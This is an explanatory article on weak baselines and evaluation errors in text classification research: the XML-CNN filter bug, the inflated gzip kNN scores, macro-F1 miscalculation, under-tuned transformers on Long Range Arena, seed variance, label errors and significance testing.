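Chen and colleagues presume that the 2017 comparison ran Kim's network with sideways filters, because a run with such filters scored 45.38, close to the published 42.84. Unlike that run, the 2017 baseline used the softmax loss. But the loss cannot explain such a low score, because Kim's network scored 72.78 with softmax when it had correct filters and tuned settings.

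A further test showed why the faults cancel. With sideways filters, XML-CNN scored 58.14 with ordinary max-pooling and 76.48 with no pooling. With correct filters, it scored 74.67 with max-pooling and 53.61 without. Chen and colleagues suggest that a few phrases matter much more than the rest of a document, so taking the maximum along the words helps find them, whereas all the entries of a word vector are about equally useful. The better score for sideways filters without pooling may also have a simpler explanation. A sideways filter that weights all word positions about equally computes something close to an average of the document's word vectors, much like fastText. Max-pooling keeps only the largest entry of that average, which discards most of the information about the topic that the full average preserves.

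### What remained after correct coding and tuning

Chen and colleagues then tuned each version with 48 random trials per dataset. The scores below are P@1 on the test sets. The last three datasets have about 31,000, 13,000 and 670,000 labels.

| Network | EUR-Lex | Wiki10-31K | AmazonCat-13K | Amazon-670K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's network, softmax loss | 72.78 | 80.70 | 92.85 | 27.23 |
| Kim's network, multi-label loss | 80.93 | 82.78 | 93.41 | 33.38 |
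| with dynamic pooling added | 77.88 | 83.37 | 93.65 | 34.61 |
| with a hidden layer added | 76.56 | 81.73 | 94.73 | 33.86 |
| with both added (XML-CNN as described) | 78.94 | 84.70 | 94.78 | 35.69 |

The new loss function raised P@1 on all four datasets, by between 0.6 and 8.2 points. XML-CNN leads Kim's network with softmax, the 2017 comparison, by 6.2 points on EUR-Lex instead of the published 33.5, and by 8.5 on Amazon-670K instead of 20.2. The loss function accounts for all of the lead on EUR-Lex and most of the lead on Amazon-670K.

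The evidence for the other two changes is mixed. With the multi-label loss, Kim's network beats XML-CNN by 2.0 points on EUR-Lex and trails it by 1.4 to 2.3 on the other three datasets. P@1 is not very informative on Wiki10-31K, because one label applies to about 80% of the documents and a system that always ranked it first would score about 80. XML-CNN leads by 3.7 points on that dataset when measured by P@3.

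Dynamic pooling also increases the number of weights in the network. When Chen and colleagues used the same number of weights for extra filters with ordinary pooling, P@3 and P@5 were higher on all three datasets, although P@1 was sometimes lower. The hidden layer can increase memory use, although it was meant to reduce it, because tuning favoured layers of 512 or 1,024 units. With 384 pooled values and 670,091 labels, a direct output layer needs 257 million weights, and inserting a hidden layer of 512 units raises the total to 343 million. Chen and colleagues recommend Kim's network with the multi-label loss as the baseline, plus a hidden layer if memory is short.

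After tuning, the faulty XML-CNN code had the highest score on Amazon-670K, at 38.02. Its filters depend on word position, but this dependence may matter less there because the documents average under 250 words. The 2017 code may therefore contain a useful design for short texts, though it differs from the design described in the paper.

### A compression program scored too generously

A scoring error can distort a comparison even when every model runs correctly. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, proposed classifying texts with gzip, a common program that shrinks files by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. Two texts on the same topic tend to share strings, so they compress better when joined than two unrelated texts do. If the two texts compress to a and b bytes separately, with a the smaller number, and to j bytes when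 joined, the distance between them is

(j − a) / b

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 150 bytes, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If the texts share little and the joined text compresses to 210 bytes, the distance is 0.92. The method requires no training and classifies a new text by computing that text's distance to every training text and taking the most common label among the k nearest.

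Jiang and colleagues reported that their gzip method reached 93.7% accuracy on AG News, compared with 94.4% for BERT. They also reported that it beat BERT on all five datasets in languages or spellings absent from BERT's pre-training, including news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

They used k = 2, which creates a problem when the two neighbours disagree. Suppose a story's true label is Business, its nearest neighbour is labelled Sci/Tech and its second nearest Business. A working classifier has to choose one label. It would be wrong if it followed the nearer neighbour and right half the time if it picked at random. The released code counted the answer as correct because one of the two labels matched. This rule checks whether either of two guesses is right, while BERT was scored on one guess per text. With two equally common classes, neighbours chosen at random would score 75% under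 this rule instead of 50%.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, showed that for k = 2 the expected accuracy with random tie-breaking is (O + P)/2, where O is the accuracy if every tie that includes the correct label counts as right, and P is the accuracy if every such tie counts as wrong. In Ken Schutte's re-run of the method, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, O is 93.7% on AG News and the expected accuracy is 86.3%. P must therefore be 78.9%, so the code had counted ties as correct for about 15% of the test stories.

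Always following the nearer neighbour is the same as using only one neighbour. The table compares Schutte's accuracies for that version with the published scores for gzip and BERT, and with those of a linear SVM that Opitz ran with default settings. Sogou is Chinese news spelled in Latin letters.

| Dataset | gzip, as published | gzip, one neighbour | BERT | SVM on TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7 | 87.6 | 94.4 | – |
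| 20 Newsgroups | 68.5 | 60.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| ohsumed | 52.1 | 36.5 | 74.1 | 68.1 |
| R8 | 95.4 | 91.3 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| R52 | 89.6 | 85.2 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 88.9 |
| Kirundi news | 90.5 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Swahili news | 92.7 | 85.0 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Sogou | 97.5 | 95.1 | 95.2 | – |

With one neighbour, gzip scores below BERT on every dataset in the table, though only by a few tenths of a point on Kinyarwanda and Sogou. The tie rule explains only part of the drop, since Schutte got just 48.1% on ohsumed even with the original rule. Using more neighbours helps a little, and his best fairly scored result on AG News is 89.8%.

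The fifth dataset on which gzip had beaten BERT, a set of short Filipino texts, was not a valid test. Schutte found that the code had loaded the same 4,015 texts for training and testing. A nearest-neighbour method can find the identical text in the training data, and gzip scored 99.9%. In the Kirundi data, 90% of the distinct test texts also appear in the training data, and in the Kinyarwanda data 24% do. These copies could help any of the models, so the scores on those two datasets are a poor guide to accuracy on new text.

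Jiang and colleagues had disclosed the scoring rule in an appendix, saying that they set k = 2 for all the nearest-neighbour methods and reported "the maximum possible accuracy". The lead author later defended the calculation on the project's GitHub page. The rule treats gzip and the paper's other nearest-neighbour methods alike, but gzip's scores are still not comparable with those of BERT or any other trained classifier, and those comparisons were the paper's main claims. Jiang and colleagues also gave the neural networks an advantage by selecting the networks' settings on test data, which tends to inflate scores.

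The paper also had weak word-count and convolutional baselines. Its logistic regression on TF-IDF features scored 54.9% on ohsumed, 13 points below Opitz's SVM. Jiang and colleagues left this baseline out of the comparison on the five unfamiliar datasets. Their word-level convolutional network scored 81.7% on AG News, while the one-layer network that Le and colleagues ran in 2017 scored 92.2%. Pre-trained word vectors, which Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out, may explain part of that difference. Kasturi and Markov had already noted in *Text Ranking and Classification using Data Compression* (2021) that Naive Bayes clearly outperformed gzip-based classification and ran much faster. Jiang and colleagues cite that paper but did not test Naive Bayes.

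Opitz ran the SVM on seven of the datasets in the table, where it averaged 87.8% and BERT averaged 88.1%. The SVM, an old word-count model, therefore rivalled BERT on these topic datasets, but gzip did not. Opitz also replaced gzip with a cruder distance based on the share of longer words that two texts have in common. With one neighbour, this distance beat gzip on six of the seven datasets, which suggests that gzip was mostly detecting shared words.

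Part of the claim about small training sets holds up. With five examples per class and one neighbour, gzip scored 34.0% on Kinyarwanda and 42.6% on Swahili, compared with 24.0% and 39.6% for BERT. On Kirundi it scored 3.6 points lower than BERT. The SVM scored higher than both on all three, with scores from 46.1% to 63.9%.

### A miscalculated F1 in medical coding

A scoring error can affect a whole field. In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) reran leading models for medical coding, a task on which researchers had copied an untuned convolutional baseline for years. They found that several models had underperformed because of weak configurations, badly sampled training and test sets, and insufficient evaluation. They also found that earlier papers had calculated macro-F1 poorly, and that correcting the calculation doubled the score.

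Macro-F1 can change this much because of how a program treats codes that never occur in the test set. Suppose two of four codes occur in the test set, with F1 scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model never predicts the two that are absent. The F1 of each absent code is zero divided by zero. Macro-F1 is 0.25 if the program records this as zero and 0.5 if it leaves those codes out. With thousands of rare codes, a badly sampled test set can miss many of them.

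If every model's score contains the same error, their ranking may change little, so the error is less harmful than the gzip rule, which favoured one kind of method. But if researchers calculate macro-F1 correctly for a new model and copy the baselines' scores from older papers, a model no better than its baseline would appear to have doubled the score. The weak configurations that Edin and colleagues found are a separate problem, since they can change the ranking even when macro-F1 is calculated correctly.

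### Checks that would have caught the errors

Reproducing the published scores would not have exposed the faults in XML-CNN or the gzip comparison. Chen and colleagues' copy of the XML-CNN code scored 75.50 on EUR-Lex, within a point of the published result, and Schutte matched the published 93.7% on AG News exactly with the original tie rule. Reproduction can also be slow. The XML-CNN release included no evaluation code, and Chen and colleagues had to get the original word list from the owner of a data repository. Several quicker checks test for these faults directly.

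Printing the length of a feature map would have been enough to reveal the sideways filters. A filter eight words wide should produce 493 values from a 500-word document, but a sideways filter eight entries wide produces 293 from 300-entry word vectors. Researchers can also test a network by placing the same phrase near the start and then near the end of an otherwise blank document. After ordinary max-pooling, a correct network gives identical values for both. A third check is to run the copy of a baseline on a dataset from its original paper. If a copy of Kim's network fell far below 81.5% on MR under Kim's evaluation procedure, it would need fixing before it served as a baseline on other datasets.

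A test with random labels would have exposed the tie rule. If every training text in AG News gets a random label, accuracy should fall to about 25%, because the test set has four equally common classes, but under the gzip paper's rule it would be about 44%. A safer design has each classifier save one label per text and a separate program score those labels, so that the true label cannot influence how a tie is broken. Searching for texts that appear in both the training and test sets takes little effort and would have caught the Filipino error. Counting the test texts would also have caught it, since the paper lists 500 and the code loaded 4,015.

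A scoring program should return 1 when the true labels are submitted as predictions. A macro-F1 program that scores codes absent from the true labels as zero fails this test, because even perfect predictions get less than 1. Tests like this can't detect a poorly configured baseline. To find one, researchers have to compare each baseline with the best published result for the same model on the same data split, and investigate if theirs is much lower.

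## When the transformer is the under-tuned baseline

Researchers have under-tuned transformer baselines as well as simpler ones. Several architectures have beaten a transformer that scored far below what others later achieved with the same design. The clearest case involves film reviews that models read one character at a time.

### A low score that later papers copied

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced six tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 symbols to compare the standard transformer with ten variants designed to process long inputs more efficiently. In the Text task, each model receives an IMDb review as a sequence of up to 4,000 bytes, which in English are mostly single characters, so it has to learn which letters form words as well as which words signal praise.

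The standard transformer scored 64.27% and the best variant 65.90%, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Tay and colleagues, models without pre-training scored in the high 80s on the same reviews when given whole words.

These scores came from a single set of hyperparameters. Every model had six layers, the same width and learning rate, and 20,000 training steps. Tay and colleagues warned that aggressive tuning might change the best scores and the models' ranking. They also ruled out pre-training, partly to keep the benchmark affordable and partly because earlier researchers had confused its benefits with those of new architectures.

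Developers of new architectures then used 64.27% as the score to beat. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4, a state-space model. Each S4 layer reads a sequence of inputs u and updates a hidden state x, from which it computes an output y:

x_n = A·x_{n−1} + B·u_n, y_n = C·x_n

Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives y_n = Σ_k (C·Aᵏ·B)·u_{n−k}. This is a convolution in which the input k steps back has the weight C·Aᵏ·B. If A is 0.5 and B and C are 1, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The filter can therefore span the whole text, though only a few learned numbers determine its weights. Gu and colleagues describe S4 as closely related to a depthwise convolutional network with filters as long as the input.

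S4 first scored 76.02% on the Text task. An updated version of the paper reports 86.82% for the same model after "only minor hyperparameter changes". The transformer's score stayed at 64.27%, so S4's lead grew from 11.75 to 22.55 points. Nearly half of the final lead came from tuning S4 further without doing the same for the transformer.

### Pre-training on the task's own reviews

In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) tested how much of the gap came from the training procedure. Using no outside text, they hid 15% of the characters in the training reviews, trained a transformer to predict them, and then fine-tuned it on the sentiment labels. A 2,000-character review has only one sentiment label but gives the model 300 hidden characters to predict, so predicting characters provides far more feedback about spelling and common phrases than training on the labels alone.

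The first transformer was the one from the 2020 benchmark. The second used rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding position that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Scores are accuracies in percent.

| Model | From scratch | Pre-trained on the task's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 design | 64.27 | 89.27 |
| Transformer with rotary embeddings | 79.08 | 91.02 |
| S4 | 86.82 | 90.34 |

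The 25-point gain in the first row overstates the effect of pre-training, because Amos and colleagues also searched for better learning rates and batch sizes and changed how the model combines its token vectors for the classifier. The second row is a cleaner test, because they trained both versions themselves. Pre-training added 11.94 points there. The from-scratch version scored 14.81 points above the 2020 score, so better training and position encoding closed about two-thirds of S4's lead without pre-training.

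S4 still led by 7.74 points when both models were trained from scratch, a real advantage for anyone who trains on characters with only 25,000 labelled reviews. After pre-training, the transformer led by 0.68 points.

Extra computation does not explain the transformer's gain. In another test, Amos and colleagues gave each model 30 passes through the reviews in total. The transformer scored 79.08% when all 30 passes trained it on sentiment labels and 90.20% when the first six trained it to predict hidden characters instead. The same change raised S4's score from 87.51% to 89.50%.

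Pre-training on a large general collection also helped, but it led to a lower final score than pre-training on the reviews. Pythia 70M, a small language model, scored 83.41% after fine-tuning, compared with 69.29% when its weights started at random. Its pre-training used multi-character tokens while fine-tuning used single characters, which probably reduced the benefit of pre-training.

Weak baselines remained in use after the paper by Amos and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference. *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) presents a model called Converter that scored 86.44% on the Text task and beat every baseline in its comparison, including a standard transformer. So every baseline scored below 86.44%, which is lower than the published scores of both S4 (86.82%) and the pre-trained transformer (91.02%).

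### How much context the reviews require

The benchmark was meant to test whether models can connect distant parts of a text. A high score on the Text task would be evidence of this ability if the task required it. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, by training four-layer convolutional networks with filters of different widths. The reach in the table is the maximum distance, in bytes, that information can travel through all four layers.

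| Filter width in bytes | 5 | 7 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach in each direction | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Accuracy (%) | 88.96 | 90.61 | 90.56 | 90.26 | 89.33 | 85.41 |

The best network could relate characters only within a 25-byte window, about four or five words. It scored slightly higher than the 90.43% of MEGA, a model that combines attention with a moving average over the sequence. Wider filters lowered accuracy. The network still used evidence from the whole review, but only by combining many short passages, much as a phrase-count model does.

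The 0.18-point lead over MEGA does not show that short convolutions are better. Miralles-González and colleagues trained their transformers to predict hidden bytes and sentiment at the same time. If they trained the short convolutions the same way, those models had an advantage over MEGA, which was trained on labels alone. The main finding does not depend on that lead, because a model that cannot connect distant words scored about as high as any previously reported. On Pathfinder, an image task in the same benchmark, narrow filters did no better than guessing, so short range is not enough for every task.

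Tay and colleagues had offered evidence that their tasks needed long-range context. They measured the average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to, weighted by attention, and found it high on every task. But a transformer that spread its attention evenly over 4,000 bytes would have an average distance of about 1,333, even if it had learned nothing. The measurement came from a model that scored 64.27% on this task, and Tay and colleagues noted that a better model might need only shorter ranges.

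Two other findings support the importance of nearby characters. When Amos and colleagues pre-trained S4 on the reviews, it learned filters that were more local than its standard starting filters. Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, narrowed the transformer's deficit across the benchmark with small changes that made attention smoother and more local. The original transformer's low score on reviews is therefore weak evidence about its ability to use distant context. More likely, limited data made it hard for the transformer to learn that neighbouring letters belong together, an assumption built into convolutions.

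### Neural networks that lose to word counts

A transformer can be a weak baseline even with ordinary tokens. In the 2021 comparison by Tay and colleagues, the transformer trained from scratch scored 84.25% on AG News, and the three convolutional models scored between 81.24% and 87.22%.

All four scores are below those of much simpler models on the same dataset. In 2015, Zhang and colleagues got 88.81% from raw counts of single words and 92.36% from TF-IDF with phrases. FastText scored 92.5%. The Naive Bayes classifier that Sada and colleagues trained on about 10,000 examples, a twelfth of the training data, scored 89.1%. The pattern is similar on IMDb, where the four neural networks scored between 84.81% and 85.88%. The logistic regression in the benchmark by Reusens and colleagues had a macro-F1 of 0.87 on IMDb, and macro-F1 is close to accuracy when two classes are equally common.

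A network that reads a text in order has access to nearly everything a word-count model uses. If it scores lower, it probably wasn't trained well enough to extract information that is easy to find. The lightweight convolution's 2.97-point lead over the transformer on AG News is then a difference between two poorly trained models. It may show which architecture performs better under an unsuitable training procedure, but not which would be more accurate after good training.

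The procedure may well have been unsuitable. Each model had about 230 million parameters, or roughly 1,900 for every training text in AG News. That size suits a model pretrained on billions of words, but a model that starts with random weights can easily memorize 120,000 short news items instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

The weak baseline also exaggerates the benefit of pre-training. Pre-training raised the transformer's score on AG News by 9.29 points to 93.54%, only 1.18 points above the best word-count model from 2015. The comparison between pre-trained models is more reliable, since the transformer's score is within a point of the 94.4% that Jiang and colleagues reported for BERT.

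### Smaller transformers for smaller datasets

Hassani, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers*, showed that a transformer doesn't need hundreds of millions of parameters to do well on AG News. They worked mainly on images but also trained small transformers on text. Their compact design makes three changes:

- It reduces the number of parameters to as few as 0.24 million.
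- It replaces the usual special classification token with a learned weighted average of all the output vectors. A linear layer g gives each vector a score, and the classifier receives softmax(g(X))·X, where X holds the vectors.
- It applies a convolution and max-pooling before the first transformer layer.

The table adds these changes one after another. Parameter counts leave out the word vectors, and scores are accuracies in percent.

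| Model | Parameters | AG News | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, 6 layers | 4.34 million | 93.55 | 85.87 |
| Standard transformer, 2 layers | 1.09 million | 93.28 | 86.01 |
| Smaller transformer, 2 layers | 0.24 million | 93.02 | 87.69 |
| with the weighted average | 0.24 million | 93.24 | 87.68 |
| with the convolution as well | 0.28 million | 93.38 | 89.13 |

On IMDb, the smaller size added 1.68 points and the convolution another 1.45, while the weighted average made no difference. All nine compact models with convolutions scored higher (88.68% to 89.13%) than all three standard transformers (85.87% to 86.01%). The compact design has no clear advantage on AG News, where the compact models scored 92.86% to 93.80% and the standard ones 93.25% to 93.55%.

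The standard transformers matter more for judging the 2021 comparison. All three scored at least nine points higher on AG News than the 230-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch. The best scored 93.55%, about the same as the pre-trained transformer's 93.54%.

However, Hassani and colleagues used fixed GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. These vectors might account for part of the nine points, though fastText got 92.5% without pre-trained vectors, so a high score on AG News does not require them. Hassani and colleagues also reported validation accuracy, which can be slightly too high when researchers use it to choose settings.

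On IMDb, the best compact model scored about five points below the 94.16% that the pre-trained transformer reached in the 2021 comparison. Large-scale pre-training therefore still clearly helps with sentiment classification, even compared with a well-chosen small model, but most of its apparent benefit disappears on AG News.

### BERT's own pre-training

Pre-trained transformers can be under-tuned too, and more careful fine-tuning may not fix the problem. RoBERTa, released in 2019, kept BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer and on about ten times as much text, without the task of judging whether one passage follows another. The RoBERTa paper concluded that BERT's original training had been far too short.

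In runs by Scherp and colleagues that used the same learning rate for fine-tuning, BERT scored 71.46% on ohsumed and RoBERTa scored 75.08%. That 3.6-point gain is larger than BERT's lead of about two points over the best SVM on the dataset. A new model that narrowly beats a carefully fine-tuned BERT may therefore still lose to RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but better pre-training.

### Comparing the loser with its best known score

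Readers can check any of these comparisons by looking up the losing model's best reported score on the same dataset. If that score is higher than the winner's, the winner may have won because the loser was run poorly. The table applies this check to three victories over transformers, one over a convolutional network and one over a word-count model. EUR-Lex scores are P@1 and the rest are accuracies.

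| Winner and loser | Dataset | Winner's score | Loser's score | Loser's best score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 over a transformer | Long Range Arena, Text | 86.82 | 64.27 | 91.02 |
| Lightweight convolution over a transformer, from scratch | AG News | 87.22 | 84.25 | 93.55 |
| GLTC, a graph network, over BERT | ohsumed | 71.82 | 60.46 | 73.54 |
| XML-CNN over Kim's network | EUR-Lex | 76.38 | 42.84 | 80.93 |
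| BERT over a single-word SVM | MR | 86.61 | 76.36 | 78.24 |

Only BERT's victory over the SVM survives, even though the SVM's best score comes from a version that also counted two-word phrases.

Even if a comparison fails the check, the losing model may not be the better one, because its best score may come from more favourable conditions. The transformer needed pre-training to reach 91.02% on the Text task, and its 79.08% without pre-training is still below S4's score. The 93.55% on AG News required pre-trained word vectors. Kim's network needed a different loss function to reach 80.93 on EUR-Lex.

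The check also favours popular models, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Hundreds of people have run BERT, while a little-known model may have only one published result. In that case, a word-count model trained on the same texts gives a minimum score that any competently trained classifier should reach.

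## When a difference in score is too small to count

Even if researchers code, tune and score two models with equal care, one will nearly always score slightly higher. A small difference can come from the particular texts in the test set, random choices during training, wrong labels or the number of models compared.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the texts that a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a model with accuracy p on n independently chosen texts, the typical size of this variation is the standard error:

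SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the 2021 comparison by Tay and colleagues, the pre-trained transformer scored 93.54% on AG News, which has 7,600 test stories. The standard error of that score is √(0.9354 × 0.0646/7,600), or 0.28 points. About 95% of samples would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score because both scores vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the gap's standard error as √(SE_A² + SE_B²) when the scores are treated as independent. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 times this error, since equally accurate models would differ by that much in only about 5% of samples. The table applies this threshold to the best pre-trained convolution's lead over the transformer, using the dataset sizes listed in the paper.

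| Dataset | Texts | Standard error of the transformer's score | Best convolution's lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Toxic | 234,564 | 0.06 | 2.38 | 0.15 |
| Civil Comments | 205,781 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| IMDb | 25,000 | 0.15 | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| AG News | 7,600 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 1,800 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| TREC | 500 | 1.09 | 0.60 | 2.97 |
| S140 | 359 | 2.57 | 1.20 | 7.09 |

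Only the leads on the two toxicity datasets exceed sampling error. The transformer's one win, on IMDb, does not.

Two of the listed test set sizes are probably wrong. Every S140 score in the paper corresponds to a whole number of tweets out of 498, not 359, which would make the standard error 2.2 points and the convolutional network's lead six tweets. Seven of the eight SST-2 scores fit a set of 872 sentences, which would make the lead on SST-2 one sentence. The lead is three questions on TREC and 30 stories on AG News.

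By the same arithmetic, the near-tie on AG News is compatible with anything from a 0.4-point lead for the transformer to a 1.2-point lead for the convolutional network. On TREC the range is wider, from a 2.4-point lead for the transformer to a 3.6-point lead for the convolutional network. The evidence that the two architectures are about equally good at classifying single texts therefore comes mainly from AG News and IMDb, and hardly at all from TREC or S140.

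### Comparing models text by text

These thresholds are stricter than necessary because both models classified the same texts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to two students' exam results. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both students sat the same exam, because easier questions can't explain it.

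A paired test uses this information by ignoring the texts that both models got right or both got wrong. In McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard choice for comparing classifiers, b is the number of texts that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second got right. The test computes

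χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

On AG News, the leading model classifies 30 more stories correctly than the other. If it alone was right on 115 stories and the other model alone was right on 85, McNemar's χ² is 30²/200, or 4.5, and the lead is significant. If those counts were 215 and 185, χ² is 2.25 and the lead is not significant. The lead is significant only if the stories that exactly one model got right number fewer than about 234, or 3% of the test set. There would be about 890 such stories if the models' mistakes were unrelated, but real models tend to fail on the same difficult texts. The paper gives only overall scores, so readers cannot tell whether the lead is significant.

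Comparing the two models question by question does not make the convolutional network's lead on TREC statistically significant. In the best case for the convolutional network, it got three questions right that the transformer missed, and the transformer got none right that the convolutional network missed. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time, so a split this uneven could easily be due to chance.

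When item-by-item results are missing, Wang's rule of thumb is to use the standard error of a single model's score as the standard error of the paired difference. The two were usually close across more than 100,000 pairs of language models. By this rule, the lead needed on AG News is about 0.55 points, still more than 0.39.

All these formulas assume that the texts are independent. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, tripled once the calculation allowed for this grouping. Posts from the same discussion in 20 Newsgroups could also lead the formulas to understate the standard error.

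### Missing real differences

A lead that fails a significance test may still be real. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If the convolutional network's true lead on AG News were 0.39 points, an unpaired test would detect it only about 17% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 60,000 test stories.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that researchers detect. In this example, a measured lead must be at least 0.77 points to be significant, so every significant lead would be at least about twice the true lead. If researchers publish only significant results, the published leads will be too large on average.

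Card and colleagues estimated statistical power for the tasks in GLUE. On SST-2, where the best score was 97.2%, a new model needed a lead of about 1.02 points for 80% power. The papers they surveyed claimed an average improvement of 0.57 points. Only 46% of all the improvements they examined had adequate predicted power, and about 51% would probably have been significant. These are estimates, because most of the papers reported no significance test and Card and colleagues had to predict how often the models agreed. They suggested expanding SST-2's test set or retiring the dataset.

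### Variation between seeds

A neural network's score also depends on its seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two systems for finding names in text and showed that changing the seed can reverse their published ranking. Ma and Hovy's system used a convolutional network to read the characters of each word, and the system by Lample and colleagues used an LSTM.

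| System | Published F1 | Seeds | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy (convolutional) | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues (LSTM) | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

Ma and Hovy concluded that their convolutional system was significantly better than the LSTM system, but the LSTM system had the higher median score over many seeds. None of the 86 reruns of the convolutional system reached its published score. When Reimers and Gurevych kept everything else the same, character-level LSTMs and convolutional networks performed about equally well at finding names, so the reversal does not show that LSTMs process characters better.

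Choosing the seed with the highest validation score did not always give the highest test score. The LSTM run that ranked first on validation data scored 90.31 on the test set, while the run that ranked second scored 91.00.

For BERT-base, Scherp and colleagues report standard deviations over five runs of 0.18 points on 20 Newsgroups, 0.24 on R8, 0.33 on R52, 0.38 on MR and 0.54 on ohsumed. Lowering BERT's learning rate raised its average score on ohsumed by 2.08 points, more than six times the standard error estimated from the variation between seeds, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck. The 0.25-point gain on MR is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be luck.

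Some datasets are far less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* — a 2025 study

 of fine-tuned language models — reports variances over five seeds that correspond to a standard deviation of 4.3 points on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, but only 0.3 on QQP. The same study suggests that larger datasets or simpler decisions explain the greater stability of tasks like QQP.

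Tay and colleagues report no results from multiple seeds, which leaves the 0.67-point lead on Civil Comments in doubt. If each model's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, roughly the same as BERT's, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, and a gap of 0.67 would not be unusual. Scores may vary less between seeds on Civil Comments, which has 3.8 million training texts, but unequal tuning could also produce a lead of this size.

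Averaging over seeds does not remove sampling error. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If each model gives the same answers on every run, the two-point gap will never change. But each score has a standard error of five points, so another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets. They used a classifier to flag examples whose labels looked doubtful and showed each one to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. By this measure, at least 1.09% of the test labels in 20 Newsgroups and 2.90% in IMDb are wrong, along with an estimated 3.90% of the labels in a collection of Amazon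 reviews.

The true error rates may be higher, because the workers saw only texts that had been flagged, and the classifiers that flagged them were simple word-based models. But many of the counted errors are disagreements. Of the 725 IMDb labels counted as wrong, a majority of workers preferred the opposite label for only 173, and they reached no majority on the other 552. The pre-trained transformer in the 2021 comparison misclassified about 1,460 IMDb reviews, so disputed labels could account for up to half of its mistakes.

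Random label errors shrink the gap between models but rarely reverse it. With two classes and a share e of labels flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a scores a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e on average. This multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − 2e, so with 2.9% of labels wrong, a two-point lead becomes 1.88 points.

Systematic errors are more serious because a model can learn to reproduce them. Northcutt and colleagues found this in image classification, where larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones but did worse on the same images once the labels were corrected. Correcting the labels did not change the overall rankings on two image datasets, but on one of them a small network would have overtaken a larger one if the share of mislabelled images in the test set had been six percentage points higher. If text classifiers behave the same way, wrong labels favour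 large transformers over simple models, but Northcutt and colleagues did not test this.

Later evidence is mixed on whether correcting a benchmark changes how models rank. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a case in which better tests for a programming benchmark cut scores by up to 29% but reordered only models that were nearly tied. But *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after correction on a task where models turn questions into database queries. In text classification, *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports that three language models scored only 36% to 46% on hate-speech detection with the original labels, and higher with new labels that took each user's other posts into account.

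### Many models on one test set

Comparing more models increases the lead that luck alone can produce. Tay and colleagues tested a transformer and three convolutions on seven datasets. If all four models were equally accurate, each would have the same chance of the top score, and the best convolution would beat the transformer on three datasets out of four on average. Convolutions would then be expected to win on 5.25 of the seven datasets, with a 44% chance of winning on six or more. They won on six, so the number of wins is no evidence that convolutions are better, although their leads on the toxicity datasets are too large to be sampling error.

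Popular datasets produce more false positives because researchers test more models on them. If 20 new models are compared with a baseline at the 5% threshold and none is really better or worse, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, it raises the lead needed from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors.

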